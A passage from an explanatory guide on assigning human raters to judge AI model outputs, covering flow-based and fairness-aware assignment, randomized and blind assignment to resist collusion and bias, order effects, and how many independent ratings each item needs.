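The assigner can run a program that finds the maximum flow through the network instead of checking every group of items separately, which would be impossible for a large dataset. If less than N × K reaches the sink, no full assignment exists, and the lines that form the bottleneck show which group of items is short of raters and by how much.

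The assigner then has to relax something. In the case of the 20 Polish readers, the shortage is 260 judgements, and there are several ways to close it:

- Recruit nine more Polish readers at the same load limit.
- Raise the limit for the 20 existing readers from 32 items to 45.
- Cut the judgements per item. There is enough capacity for three on every Polish item and a fourth on 100 of them.
- Leave some items for later, when the readers have capacity again.

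An assigner who wants a usable plan in the meantime can add an imaginary rater to the network, with no load limit and a heavy penalty for each judgement it supplies. The best plan then uses the imaginary rater only where no real rater is available, and each judgement assigned to it is a gap to fill. The penalty must outweigh any gain in suitability from leaving an extra gap, so that the program leaves as few gaps as possible.

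Conflict rules are the one condition the program should never relax on its own. If forbidden pairs only carried a penalty, the program would break the rules where raters were scarcest, which is also where a biased rater has the most influence over the result. A person can still make an exception by changing the list of eligible pairs.

### Protecting the worst-served item

A plan can have the highest total score and still assign some items to raters who score low for them. In the three-rater example, once rater 2 is barred from A, two plans tie at 1.8. One gives B to rater 2, whose score for it is only 0.3. The other gives B to rater 3 and C to rater 2, and its lowest score is 0.4. A program that maximizes only the total could return either plan.

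*PeerReview4All*, by Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, includes a simulated conference in which the difference is much larger. Each of the 100 papers needs four reviews and each of the 100 referees can write four, so there is no spare capacity. Eighty papers are on conventional subjects and 20 on unusual ones. The 80 expert referees score 0.9 on a conventional paper and 0.5 on an unusual one, while the 20 weaker referees score 0.5 and 0.15.

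The plan with the highest total assigns all the experts to the conventional papers and leaves the unusual ones to the weaker referees. Its total is 300, but each unusual paper gets four referees whose scores add up to only 0.6. If experts take the unusual papers and weaker referees replace them on the conventional ones, the total falls to 296, but each unusual paper's score rises to 2.0. A conventional paper still gets three experts and one weaker referee. A developer could face the same choice when assigning raters to outputs in a rare language or on an obscure branch of science.

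Stelmakh, Shah and Singh therefore try to make the lowest-scoring paper's total as high as possible. With one referee per paper, their method finds the best assignment exactly. It adds eligible referee-paper pairs to an empty network, from most to least suitable, checking after each whether the pairs so far can cover every paper. In the three-rater example with the new rule, it would add rater 1 with A, rater 1 with B, rater 3 with C and rater 3 with B. It would stop after adding the fifth pair, rater 2 with C at 0.4, because only then could all three batches have a rater.

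When each paper needs several referees, finding the best assignment is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. An approximate method builds several candidate plans. For the first, it looks for one strong referee for every paper before filling the other places. For the second, it looks for two, and so on. It keeps the plan whose worst-served paper has the strongest referees, locks in that paper's referees, and repeats the process for the remaining papers.

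Stelmakh, Shah and Singh proved that their method gives the worst-served paper at least 1/K of the best possible score, where K is the number of referees per paper. With three referees, the guarantee is only a third. On a reconstruction of the ICLR 2018 conference, with 911 papers and 2,435 potential referees, the worst-served paper reached at least 98% of the best possible score. Its score was 25% higher than under the plan that maximised the total, while the average across papers was 2% lower.

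Kobren and colleagues wanted to control both the total score and the lowest score of any paper. Their FairFlow method starts from the plan with the highest total and compares each paper's score with a chosen minimum. It removes the weakest referee from each paper far below the minimum, then uses a flow to move referees to those papers from papers above the minimum, sometimes by way of papers in between. It fills any empty places and repeats until no paper is far below the minimum or another round doesn't reduce the number of such papers. FairFlow does not guarantee how fair the result will be.

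FairIR, the other method, adds the minimum to the linear program as a condition. This removes the whole-number property, so the solution may contain fractions. FairIR fixes every x that comes out as 0 or 1, drops a few conditions that involve the remaining fractions, and solves again until no fractions are left. The result may exceed a load limit by one paper, though it never did so on the conference data. A paper may also fall short of the minimum by as much as the highest score any one referee has for any paper. That shortfall is large when a paper has three referees who can each score at most 1.

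Kobren and colleagues tested these methods on data from a medical-imaging conference (MIDL) and two years of a computer-vision conference (CVPR). Each cell gives the score of the worst-served paper, then the average across papers. Score scales differ between conferences.

| Method | MIDL | CVPR 2017 | CVPR 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.90 / 1.71 | 0.00 / 2.08 | 1.37 / 22.23 |
| PeerReview4All | 0.92 / 1.67 | 0.77 / 1.96 | 12.68 / 21.48 |
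| FairIR | 0.93 / 1.71 | 0.27 / 2.05 | 7.19 / 22.18 |
| FairFlow | 0.94 / 1.68 | 0.77 / 1.69 | 11.12 / 17.98 |

Fair assignment methods made little difference at MIDL, where the referees could have written twice as many reviews as the papers needed. At CVPR 2017, the referees could have written 8,238 reviews and the papers needed 7,869. The assignment with the highest total score there gave at least one paper three referees whose scores for it were all about zero. Two of the fair methods raised that paper's score to 0.77, but PeerReview4All lowered the total by 6% and FairFlow lowered it by 18%. Spare capacity probably explains much of the difference between the two conferences, though their scores also differ in other ways.

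When Kobren and colleagues ran both algorithms on the CVPR 2017 data, PeerReview4All took 54 minutes to finish only its first round, while FairFlow took under four minutes. PeerReview4All looks like the better choice for a plan that a developer makes once, because an hour is an acceptable wait. FairFlow is more practical if the assigner expects to change the conditions and rerun the program many times.

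Minimum loads can also hurt the worst-served items. A labelling company might promise every rater some work, and the linear program can include this minimum without losing its whole-number property. At MIDL, a minimum of two papers per referee accounted for all the required reviews, so every referee got exactly two. The highest possible total fell by 26%, and at least one paper's score dropped to zero. FairIR raised the lowest score to 0.35 but reduced the total by another 3%.

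All these results are measured in suitability scores. To test whether better plans lead to more accurate answers, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh recruited 80 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked each to identify the flags of 60 countries in six regions. They estimated each worker's skill in a region from their answers to eight questions about it. Then they simulated assigning 12 other questions to 40 workers, with three workers per question, and took the majority answer. They repeated this 1,000 times with different questions and workers.

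Random assignment gave the wrong answer 39.4% of the time. Maximising the total skill score cut the errors to 11.3%, and *PeerReview4All* cut them to 10.5%, so most of the gain came from using skill scores at all. A plan that only maximised the score of the worst-served question had an error rate of 11.0%, slightly worse than PeerReview4All, because it did not go on to improve the scores of the other questions. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh expect fairness to matter more at real conferences, where skills are more specialised than in this experiment, in which most workers knew either many flags or few.

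### Rules that break the whole-number property

Some extra rules fit into the network easily. For example, to prevent two raters from the same labelling company from judging the same item, the assigner adds a separate point for each company and item, with a capacity of 1, and routes the company's raters to the item through it. Jecmen and colleagues show that conference assignment remains solvable under a rule of this kind, even when organisers randomise the assignment to prevent collusion, because each referee belongs to only one group, such as an institution. If organisers can set arbitrary limits on which pairs of referees may share a paper, the problem becomes NP-hard.

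Overlapping quotas cause similar trouble. Suppose Anna and Ben can both judge batch P, which needs one rater, and only Carla can judge batch Q. Anna and Carla work for the same company, while Ben and Carla have the same native language. To keep any group from dominating, the developer allows only one batch per company and one per language. Assigning Carla to Q then leaves no one eligible for P.

Carla can't take Q if either Anna or Ben takes P, so the developer can get only one batch judged. But a linear program would give each of the three people half a batch, which meets every quota and appears to complete one and a half batches. Rounding the halves up would break the quotas, and rounding them down would leave no batches judged.

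The assigner needs integer programming to solve such a case exactly. A typical solver first assigns Carla to Q, then excludes her from Q, solving a linear program for each case and splitting the problem again wherever a solution still has fractional assignments. This takes an instant with three people, but each further split can double the work. In *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) consider an earlier integer program with explicit rules on diversity and collusion too slow for the largest conferences.

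RAMP, a method for assigning referees to papers, turns such rules into preferences instead. It adds a bonus to a plan's total for each region represented among a paper's referees, and subtracts a penalty when past co-authors review the same paper. It approximates the curved parts of its objective with straight lines, which makes the whole problem a linear program again. It saves time by including only the most suitable referees for each paper. With more than 20,000 papers and as many referees, it took under 20 minutes. A developer could use the same technique to encourage a mix of employers and languages among its raters.

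A bonus or penalty is better suited to encouraging variety than to enforcing a ban, because a large enough gain in suitability can outweigh it. Shortlists are also risky when there are many exclusions, because an item's most suitable raters may all have conflicts or full workloads. The assigner should remove forbidden pairs before drawing up the shortlists, then check that a full assignment still exists.

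When a rule must hold without exception, Cui and colleagues sometimes run the matching twice. To make sure every paper gets an experienced referee, they first match only senior referees, then fill the remaining places with junior ones. A developer could guarantee one native speaker per item the same way. This gives up some suitability, because a native speaker with capacity left after the first round can't fill a place in the second, even if they would be the best choice.

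### Assignment when raters arrive one at a time

Everything so far depends on knowing the raters and items in advance. A labelling platform that hands out work from a queue to whoever logs in can't plan this way. The three-rater example shows how much this can lower the total. Suppose each rater, on arrival, gets the remaining batch they are best at. If rater 2 arrives before rater 1, rater 2 takes A and the total is 2.2, but if they arrive the other way round, rater 1 takes A and the total is 1.8. Rater 3's place in the order doesn't affect the total, so the average over the six possible orders is 2.0, or 91% of the best plan's total.

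Prices can prevent this loss. Suppose the platform sets a price of 0.3 for batch A and zero for the others, and gives each rater the batch with the highest score after subtracting its price. Rater 1 now scores 0.6 on A and 0.8 on B, and so takes B. Rater 2 still takes A, at 0.5, and rater 3 takes C. The total is 2.2 whatever order the raters arrive in. No money changes hands. The price only lowers A's score, so that A goes to the rater who benefits most from having it.

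These prices come from the linear program's dual, a companion problem whose solution puts a price on each limited resource. An assigner who knows all the raters can calculate the prices exactly, but a platform has to estimate them from the raters it has seen so far.

Ho and Vaughan (2012), in *Online Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing Markets*, devised a method for platforms that don't know how skilled their workers are. The platform has several types of task and wants each type done a fixed number of times. For perhaps the first tenth of arrivals, their Dual Task Assigner spreads workers across the tasks to measure their skills. It uses these measurements to set a penalty for each type of task, then gives each later arrival the task with the highest estimated skill minus penalty.

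The method falls short of a perfect plan partly because work done during the measuring stage goes to people who may be poorly suited to it, and partly because errors in the skill estimates lead to further mistakes. Ho and Vaughan proved that, with high probability, the method gets at least (1 − γ)(1 − 2ε) of the best possible total, where γ is the share of arrivals used for measuring and ε is a bound on the average error. If both are 0.1, the guarantee is 72%. Measuring for longer reduces ε but raises γ. Quadrupling the number of arrivals, with the same workers and tasks, roughly halves the error bound.

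The guarantee assumes that workers arrive in random order. Under that assumption, a platform that knows everyone's skills can get close to the best total if each task has to be done many times. For the worst possible order, Ho and Vaughan cite a guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total in closely related problems. Real arrivals may be far from random, for instance if most raters in one country log in during the same few hours.

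Ho and Vaughan also tested the method on Mechanical Turk. They paid 612 workers to sort pictures of ellipses, first showing different groups different examples so that each group learned to look for a different feature. Every worker did all eight types of task each time, so they could simulate any assignment afterwards. In a test with easy, medium and hard tasks, methods that gave each worker their apparent best task did well at first, then ran out of easy tasks and had to give hard ones to people who couldn't do them. The Dual Task Assigner kept the more skilled workers for the hard tasks and finished ahead. In a second test, where each worker was good at one of three equally common tasks, its advantage was small.

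A platform with many similar raters and items may lose little by using a simple queue. Pricing helps more when some raters can do work that others can't. *Online Decision Making in Crowdsourcing Markets* (2013) similarly reports that adaptive assignment improves on a fixed scheme when both workers and tasks are diverse.

Tasks can be assigned online, as workers arrive, even when each worker is excluded from some of them. *Online Assignment of Heterogeneous Tasks in Crowdsourcing Markets* (Assadi, Hsu and Jabbari, 2015) studies a platform that aims to complete as many tasks as possible within a budget. Each arriving worker declares which tasks they can do and what payment they want for each, and the platform may offer them only those tasks. The paper proves that, for the worst order of arrival, its method comes close to the best guarantee that any method could offer. On a labelling platform,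 conflict rules could restrict each rater's list in the same way, but the platform should apply the rules itself instead of relying on raters to declare their own conflicts.

Learning raters' skills from their work is harder for preference labels. Of the 612 workers in the ellipse experiment, 268 completed only one set of tasks, which is too little work to estimate their skill reliably, while 53 regulars did more than half the work. Ho and Vaughan also assume that the platform can measure the quality of each piece of work quickly and accurately. It can with ellipses, because each picture has a correct category. But a rater's preference between two chatbot answers may have no correct choice to compare it with, so the platform would have to estimate the rater's skill from occasional check items.

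## Random and blind assignment

An assigner can only rule out the conflicts of interest they know about. A rater may keep quiet about a relative who works for a developer or a private deal with someone who wants a particular result. Predictable matching makes this worse, because a rater who knows how matching scores are calculated can often raise their own score for the item they want to rate.

Academic conferences have had this problem. Jecmen and colleagues cite an investigation in one computer science community, which found that referees and authors had colluded to bid for each other's papers and get them accepted. Authors elsewhere have invented referees. Some referees also seek out a paper to get it rejected, for instance because it competes with their own work.

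Raters of AI outputs don't usually bid for items, but if a labelling company relies on what they say about their expertise, a rater could claim a speciality to get a particular batch. On a platform that uses a queue, a rater could log in when the items they want are likely to appear. Random assignment makes these tactics less likely to work. Blinding, or hiding information such as the model's name, makes it harder for a rater to favour anyone once they have the item.

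### Capping the probability of each pair

The method that Jecmen and colleagues devised for conferences has three steps, given here in terms of raters and items:

1. The assigner chooses a cap, q, on the probability that any rater gets any given item. The cap can be the same for every pair, or lower for pairs that look risky, such as a referee and an author who once worked together.
2. A computer solves the usual linear program, except that each xᵢⱼ is now the probability of a pair and must lie between 0 and q. Forbidden pairs stay at 0. The solution gives the highest expected total suitability that the cap allows.
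3. The computer draws one actual assignment at random, in a way that gives each pair its intended probability.

In the third step, the computer shifts probability along a loop or chain of pairs until some value becomes a whole number, as when removing fractions from an ordinary matching. Drawing each pair separately could leave one item with no raters and another with too many.

The computer picks the direction of the shift at random. Suppose a pair's probability would reach 0 or 1 after a shift of 0.2 one way or 0.3 the other. The computer picks the first direction with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. The expected change is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0, so every pair keeps its intended probability on average. The computer repeats this until every pair's probability is 0 or 1.

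With q = 0.5, the three-rater example has only one solution. Each cell gives the suitability score and then the probability:

| | Batch A | Batch B | Batch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.9, one half | 0.8, one half | forbidden |
| Rater 2 | 0.8, one half | 0.3, zero | 0.4, one half |
| Rater 3 | forbidden | 0.5, one half | 0.6, one half |

Every rater has to take a batch. Rater 1 can judge only A and B, and rater 3 only B and C, so the cap forces each of them to split evenly between the two. That covers B completely and leaves rater 2 with half of A and half of C. The expected total is half the sum of the six scores in use, or 2.0, which is 91% of the best plan's 2.2.

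The six pairs form a single loop, so the draw amounts to one coin toss. Heads gives the best plan, at 2.2. Tails gives A to rater 1, C to rater 2 and B to rater 3, at 1.8. If someone had bribed rater 2 to judge batch A, rater 2 would be assigned that batch half the time.

The loss was about the same on real conference data. Jecmen and colleagues used the reconstruction of ICLR 2018, with three referees per paper and at most six papers per referee. A cap of 0.5 kept 90.8% of the highest possible total, and the calculation took 41 seconds.

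They also simulated a cheat who bid for one target paper and against all the others. Under ordinary matching, the referee whose own work was eighth closest to the paper never got it without bidding but always got it by bidding dishonestly. Even the hundredth-closest referee had a better than one in four chance of getting it by cheating. With the cap, no referee's chance exceeded one half. The cap occasionally raised a poorly matched cheat's chance slightly, because it spreads the chance of being assigned each paper over more referees.

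### How low the cap can go

A cheat who succeeds half the time may still think it worth trying, but a lower cap on the probability of assignment requires a larger pool. If each rater has a probability of at most q of being assigned to an item, an item that needs K raters must have at least K/q eligible raters. For three raters per item, a cap of 0.5 requires six eligible raters and a cap of 0.1 requires 30. One of the small conferences that Jecmen and colleagues tested had 24 referees and needed three per paper. At q = 0.1, each paper could expect at most 2.4 referees, so no assignment could meet the cap.

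Specialist work reaches this limit quickly because few raters are eligible, and random assignment protects least when the pool is smallest. If 20 raters read Polish and each Polish item needs five judgements, the cap can't go below 0.25. When a new rule barred rater 2, only rater 1 could judge batch A, so no cap below 1 was possible.

The cap also applies to each rater separately. When three people judge an item, two dishonest raters can outvote the third. Jecmen and colleagues tested a rule that kept members of the same group off the same paper. With referees divided at random into groups of 15, the rule reduced suitability no further than the cap already had. With three very large groups, it reduced suitability by 0.9%. The rule can't separate two raters whose connection is secret, because the assigner has to know the groups.

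### Estimating what another rule would have produced

A company that always uses the plan with the highest total never sees how other pairings would have turned out. Random assignment produces some of those pairings. Saveski and colleagues used this randomness to estimate how good reviews would have been under different assignment rules, without trying each one.

Each observed review gets a weight equal to the probability of its pair under the new rule divided by the pair's probability under the rule actually used. The estimate is the average of quality times weight. Suppose the coin toss in the three-rater example gives the best plan, and a manager wants to know how good the judgements would be if the company always used that plan. Each pair's probability would rise from one half to 1, so each judgement counts double. Had the coin landed the other way, every judgement would have had a weight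 of 0. The estimate is right on average, but a single toss gives almost no information. Over thousands of pairs, the errors largely cancel out.

The weights can't be used for a pair that had no chance of occurring under the original rule. For these pairs, Saveski and colleagues calculate a range by assuming the lowest and then the highest possible review quality. To narrow the range, they can assume that a referee who matches a paper at least as well as another referee on every measure will review it at least as well. Where they could check this against actual reviews, it held in 76% to 80% of comparisons of self-reported expertise, so it is only a rough guide. They also tried assuming that similar pairs produce reviews of similar quality.

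The data came from two events that had used random assignment. A workshop with 95 papers and 35 referees capped the probability of any pairing at 0.5. At AAAI 2022, one stage assigned each paper a senior referee from a pool of 3,145, with a cap of 0.52. The workshop had given equal weight to text similarity and referees' bids. Raising the weight on text similarity to between 75% and 90% would have increased referees' expertise even on the most cautious assumptions. Above 90%, the assignments differed too much from the real one for the effect to be clear.

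Saveski and colleagues also estimated how much random assignment had reduced referees' expertise. At the workshop, removing the cap would have made little difference. At AAAI, caps of 0.6 or more would have given slightly higher expertise than tighter ones. Both effects are small compared with the 9% loss of suitability at ICLR. The events differ, but one plausible reason is that suitability scores are crude, so a referee with a slightly lower score is often just as good.

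A labelling company could use the same method but measure quality by accuracy on check items instead of raters' opinions of themselves. It would still have to assume that a rater's work on one item doesn't depend on the other items in the batch. Saveski and colleagues did not test this assumption, and a rater who has just read ten excellent answers may well be harsh on the eleventh.

### Random assignment for very large pools

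RAMP, the method Cui and colleagues designed for the largest conferences, also randomizes the assignment. It penalizes assigning past co-authors to the same paper, as well as assignments in which two people who bid for each other's papers might review them.

RAMP caps each pair's probability and also discounts high probabilities. A pair with probability x contributes its score times x − 0.1x², rather than its score times x as in ordinary matching. For two equally good referees, an even split contributes 0.95 times their score and a split of 0.9 and 0.1 contributes 0.918 times their score, so maximizing the total favors spreading the work.

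RAMP also changes how the final draw shifts probability between two referees for the same paper. It picks past co-authors where possible, and otherwise people from the same region. As one becomes more likely to get the paper, the other becomes less likely, so the two seldom review it together. In one test, this reduced co-author pairs reviewing the same paper from 199 to 26, with no loss of suitability.

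Cui and colleagues compared several methods on an artificial conference with 20,000 papers and 22,000 referees:

| Method | Time | Share of highest total | Co-author pairs on one paper | Mutual bidders reviewing each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 10 minutes | 100% | 163 | 86 |
| Integer program with explicit rules | 4.8 hours | 98.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Probability cap alone | 10 minutes | 99.9% | 172 | 86 |
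| RAMP | 18 minutes | 97.4% | 21 | 1 |

The integer program did better than RAMP on everything except speed, but it isn't random, so a cheater could still exploit it. The cap alone did not address co-authors or mutual bidders. Both random methods used a cap of 0.9, which guarantees only that a cheater fails one time in ten, so the small losses here are not comparable with the 9% loss at a cap of 0.5.

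On the ICLR 2018 papers, with simulated referee bids and co-authors, RAMP kept 98.2% of the highest total and cut co-author pairs from 19 to 6.

### Hiding which model wrote an answer

Raters can't easily favour a company if they don't know which company's model wrote each answer. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, and three general-purpose models. For each question, the software picked two of the four systems at random and showed their answers in random order as A and B, in the same format and without the vendors' names.

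Researchers can do something similar by hand. For *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), experts ranked literature surveys written by AI systems. The organisers removed the systems' names from the files, changed which system was "A" from topic to topic, and withheld automatic scores until the experts had submitted their rankings. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), participants rated 620 answers without model names. But they had collected the answers themselves, by putting 62 questions to each of ten models, and may have remembered which model gave some of them.

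Writing style can also identify a model. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The identifying patterns persisted even after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the text.

Few human raters could match that program, but some clues are easy to spot. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test in which professionals compared unlabelled work by models and people. The team removed model names from the files but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

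Developers can at least discard ratings of conversations in which a model reveals its identity. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, does this, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Rewriting every answer in a neutral style would hide more of the clues to a model's identity, but raters would then be judging the rewritten text, and developers often want them to judge style too.

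Experiments with AI judges give some idea of how much a model's name affects ratings, though people may react differently. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false labels shifted preference scores by up to 50 percentage points. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a much smaller effect from true labels. Its eight judges favoured their own medical answers when names were hidden, and revealing the names reduced this bias by about 8%. Most of the bias probably came from style, which hiding names doesn't change. However, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a judge's own model in different experiments.

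Human raters may likewise prefer the style of a chatbot they use every day. About half of the physicians in the medical comparison had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence led among both users and non-users, but by less among non-users. Feng and colleagues suggest that users may have grown accustomed to its answers, or that non-users may avoid the tool because they find its answers hard to assess.

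Blinding the physicians also did not affect who chose the questions. OpenEvidence supplied most of them from its own users' queries and sent out the surveys. Its wins on accuracy exceeded its losses by 25% of all comparisons on the questions it supplied, and by 14% on questions from HealthBench, a separate benchmark.

External auditors can't work blind in this way, because they have to arrange access with the developer whose model they are testing.

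### Order effects and other raters' answers

Raters may also favour whichever answer they read first or last. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), another NVIDIA dataset, human raters chose the second answer slightly more often than the first, a difference of 5.1%. They may have remembered the later answer better, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Randomising the order of each pair would have made the latter explanation very unlikely.

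Random order stops a rater's habit of picking the second answer from favouring one model, but the habit still pulls the result slightly towards a tie. Suppose a rater picks the second answer without thinking in 10% of comparisons, and prefers model A in 60% of the rest. If A always comes second, it wins 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 64% of comparisons. If the order is random, it wins 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 59%, one point below the 60% it would win without the habit.

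With four raters per item, it is better for the assigner to show each order to two of them. An odd number of raters can't be split evenly, but the assigner can balance the orders across the whole dataset.

Order affects AI judges far more. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, order decided the result for a median of 40% of items. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges kept their verdict in only 65% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. Position can also matter when an AI judge grades a single answer by choosing from a list of scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), some judges favoured the score at the top of the list and others favoured the one at the bottom. Balancing the order of the scores removed this advantage, but clearly improved agreement with human ratings in only eight of 12 tests, which involved the judges with the strongest bias.

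Tiredness can affect ratings in long jobs. The participants in *Response drift across frontier large language models* took two to four weeks to rate their 620 answers. The researchers arranged the answers in a Latin square, a schedule in which each model appears equally often at each stage, so that no model got more than its share of ratings from tired participants.

Raters also need to work without seeing each other's grades, or later raters may copy earlier ones. A platform can prevent this by hiding earlier grades until a rater has submitted their own, as most peer-review systems do.

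### Biases that survive both methods

Neither random nor blind assignment stops raters from comparing notes outside the platform. Jecmen and colleagues limit the chance that a dishonest referee is assigned the paper they want to influence, but leave open how to handle referees who make a deal after seeing their assignments. Blinding helps only if raters can't recognise the answer they have agreed to favour.

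A bias that every rater shares is harder to deal with. If everyone in the pool gives long answers an extra half point, any random selection of raters will do the same, whichever answer comes first and however many people judge it. Hiding the model's name doesn't help, because the raters can still see the length. In the medical comparison, every system won on accuracy more often than it lost when its answer was longer. This may be partly a bias towards length, but the longer answers may also have been better.

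Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form a preference on the spot, influenced by the wording and context of the question. In two datasets used to train AI models, they found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This shows how much a result can depend on who is in the rater pool, though it doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right.

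Random assignment can expose a bias that only part of the pool has. If a developer divides similar items at random between two labelling companies, a large and consistent difference in their grades must come from the companies. NVIDIA's preference dataset did not allow this test, because Scale AI and Translated handled different languages. Even a random split would not reveal a bias common to both companies' raters, because that bias would shift both sets of grades equally. To find a shared bias, the developer needs a comparison from outside the pool, such as items with known answers.

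## How many independent judgements an item needs

Some questions have a right answer, such as whether a program runs or whether a cited fact is true. Several raters can then vote, and the developer keeps the majority's answer. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which adds up to 0.784. For any odd number K of raters with accuracy p,

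P(majority is right) = Σ C(K, m) pᵐ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ᵐ, summed over every m above K/2

where C(K, m) is the number of ways to pick which m of the K raters are right.

| Raters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 |
| 5 | 0.837 |
| 7 | 0.874 |
| 9 | 0.901 |

Each extra pair of raters adds less accuracy than the pair before. An even number is wasteful, because four raters do no better than three if a coin toss settles ties. Majority voting lowers accuracy when raters are usually wrong. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority vote is right 35% of the time with three raters and 29% with seven.

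An average accuracy of 70% can hide items that most raters get wrong. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the items but 10% of the time on the rest, perhaps because the model's answers to those are persuasive and false. A single rater is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote is right 73.6% of the time with three raters and 74.9% with seven. Adding more raters can't raise accuracy above 75%, because the majority settles on the wrong answer to the misleading items. The developer needs to find better raters for those items or give more weight to the votes of raters who have proved accurate.

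### When raters make the same mistakes

Raters' mistakes are rarely independent. Let r be the correlation between two raters' errors, which is 0 if one person's mistake gives no clue about the other's and 1 if they always err together. The average of K ratings is then only as precise as the average of

K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

independent ratings. This is the effective number of raters. With r = 0.2, three raters count as 2.1, five as 2.8 and ten as 3.6. However many the developer hires, they never count as more than 1/r, or five. The formula is exact for averages of ratings whose errors are equally large and equally correlated, and a rough guide for majority votes.

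Raters at the same labelling company read the same instructions, practise on the same examples and get corrections from the same managers. If the instructions don't cover some kind of answer, the raters may all judge it the same way. Such shared habits may explain why the two companies that rated NVIDIA's preference data used the scale so differently.

Suppose r is 0.3 between two raters from the same company and 0 between two from different companies. Six raters from one company then count as 2.4 independent judgements, three from each of two companies count as 3.75, and two from each of three companies count as 4.6. The developer pays for six judgements in each case, so spreading an item across companies can be worth more than buying extra judgements from one company.

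The developer needs items with known answers to measure r, because two good raters often agree when both are right. Only their errors show whether they tend to be wrong together. The same problem arises with AI judges, which may share training data. The 2026 paper *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* applies the idea of effective size to panels of language models.

### Graded scales and the Spearman–Brown formula

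Many ratings are scores on a scale, with no right answer to vote on. Here the usual measure is reliability: if two separate groups of K raters scored the same items, how closely would their averages correlate? Let ρ₁ be the reliability of a single rater, meaning the correlation between two people's ratings of the same items. A share ρ₁ of the variation in single ratings then comes from real differences between items, and the remaining 1 − ρ₁ comes from the raters and from chance. Averaging K ratings keeps the share that comes from the items and divides the rest by K. The reliability of the average is therefore

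ρ_K = Kρ₁ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ₁)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910. Solving it for K gives

K = ρ_K(1 − ρ₁) / (ρ₁(1 − ρ_K)), rounded up

| Reliability of one rater | K for 0.75 | K for 0.80 | K for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

Although r and ρ₁ are both correlations between raters, a developer wants r to be low and ρ₁ to be high. Raters who share a bias towards long answers agree more, which raises ρ₁ and makes their scores look reliable. A pilot that uses one company's raters can therefore suggest too small a K.

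*PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) used the formula to plan a study of drawings by AI models. Each model got a fragment of a shape and had to turn it into the most original drawing it could. Online workers then rated the drawings from 1 to 5 for creativity and for how recognisable they were. The target was a reliability of 0.75, the threshold for "good" in published guidelines.

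The researchers did not know ρ₁ in advance, so they ran the full rating procedure on a pilot batch of 30 drawings. Single-rater reliability was 0.33 for creativity and 0.42 for recognisability. Estimates from only 30 drawings could easily be misleading, so they resampled the batch at random many times and took a cautious lower bound for each figure, 0.21 for creativity and 0.29 for recognisability. At those bounds, each drawing needed 12 raters for creativity and eight for recognisability. The researchers had set a maximum of 25 in case agreement was very poor, but they chose 12 for both questions, which came to 72,000 ratings across 3,000 drawings.

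The caution was justified, because the pilot's best estimate for creativity, 0.33, was too high. It would have called for only seven raters. In the full study, the averages of 12 ratings had a reliability of 0.80, below the 0.85 that the estimate predicted. By the Spearman–Brown formula, single-rater reliability was about 0.25, and seven raters would have reached only 0.70. Even 0.70 may be too high, because the full study's figure leaves out differences in how harsh raters are, which the pilot had counted as error.

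Reliability also depends on what people are rating. In an earlier collection of drawings by humans, raters answering the same question about creativity had a single-rater reliability of 0.39, enough to reach 0.75 with five raters. A developer who borrows K from another project assumes that the items in both projects are equally easy to tell apart.

Adding context can make agreement harder. *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026), a study of word meaning, had 921 people rate how strongly words go with certain properties, from 0 to 6. Some rated the word "bus" for motion without any context, while others saw it in a sentence about a bus parked at a station or speeding down a highway.

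| Condition | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of eight | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 0.40 | 0.84 | 14 |
| Sentence meant to weaken the link | 0.27 | 0.74 | 25 |
| Sentence meant to strengthen it | 0.24 | 0.72 | 29 |

Chatbot raters always judge answers in the context of a conversation, so the lower rows may be the better comparison, though rating words is a different task from rating answers. Raising reliability from 0.72 to 0.90 takes 29 raters instead of eight, which more than triples the cost.

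Low reliability also limits any test of an automatic scorer. Even a flawless scorer would correlate with the average of K ratings at √ρ_K, or about 0.85 when the reliability of that average is 0.72. A developer who ignores this limit may mistake noise in the ratings for errors in a reward model.

High correlation doesn't rule out a shared error either, because shifting every score by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged. Kolling and colleagues found that the average rating of four language models tracked the human consensus about as well as 2.6 to 5.1 people would. But in two of the three conditions, the models' scores were about one point too low on average.

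### Spending a fixed budget

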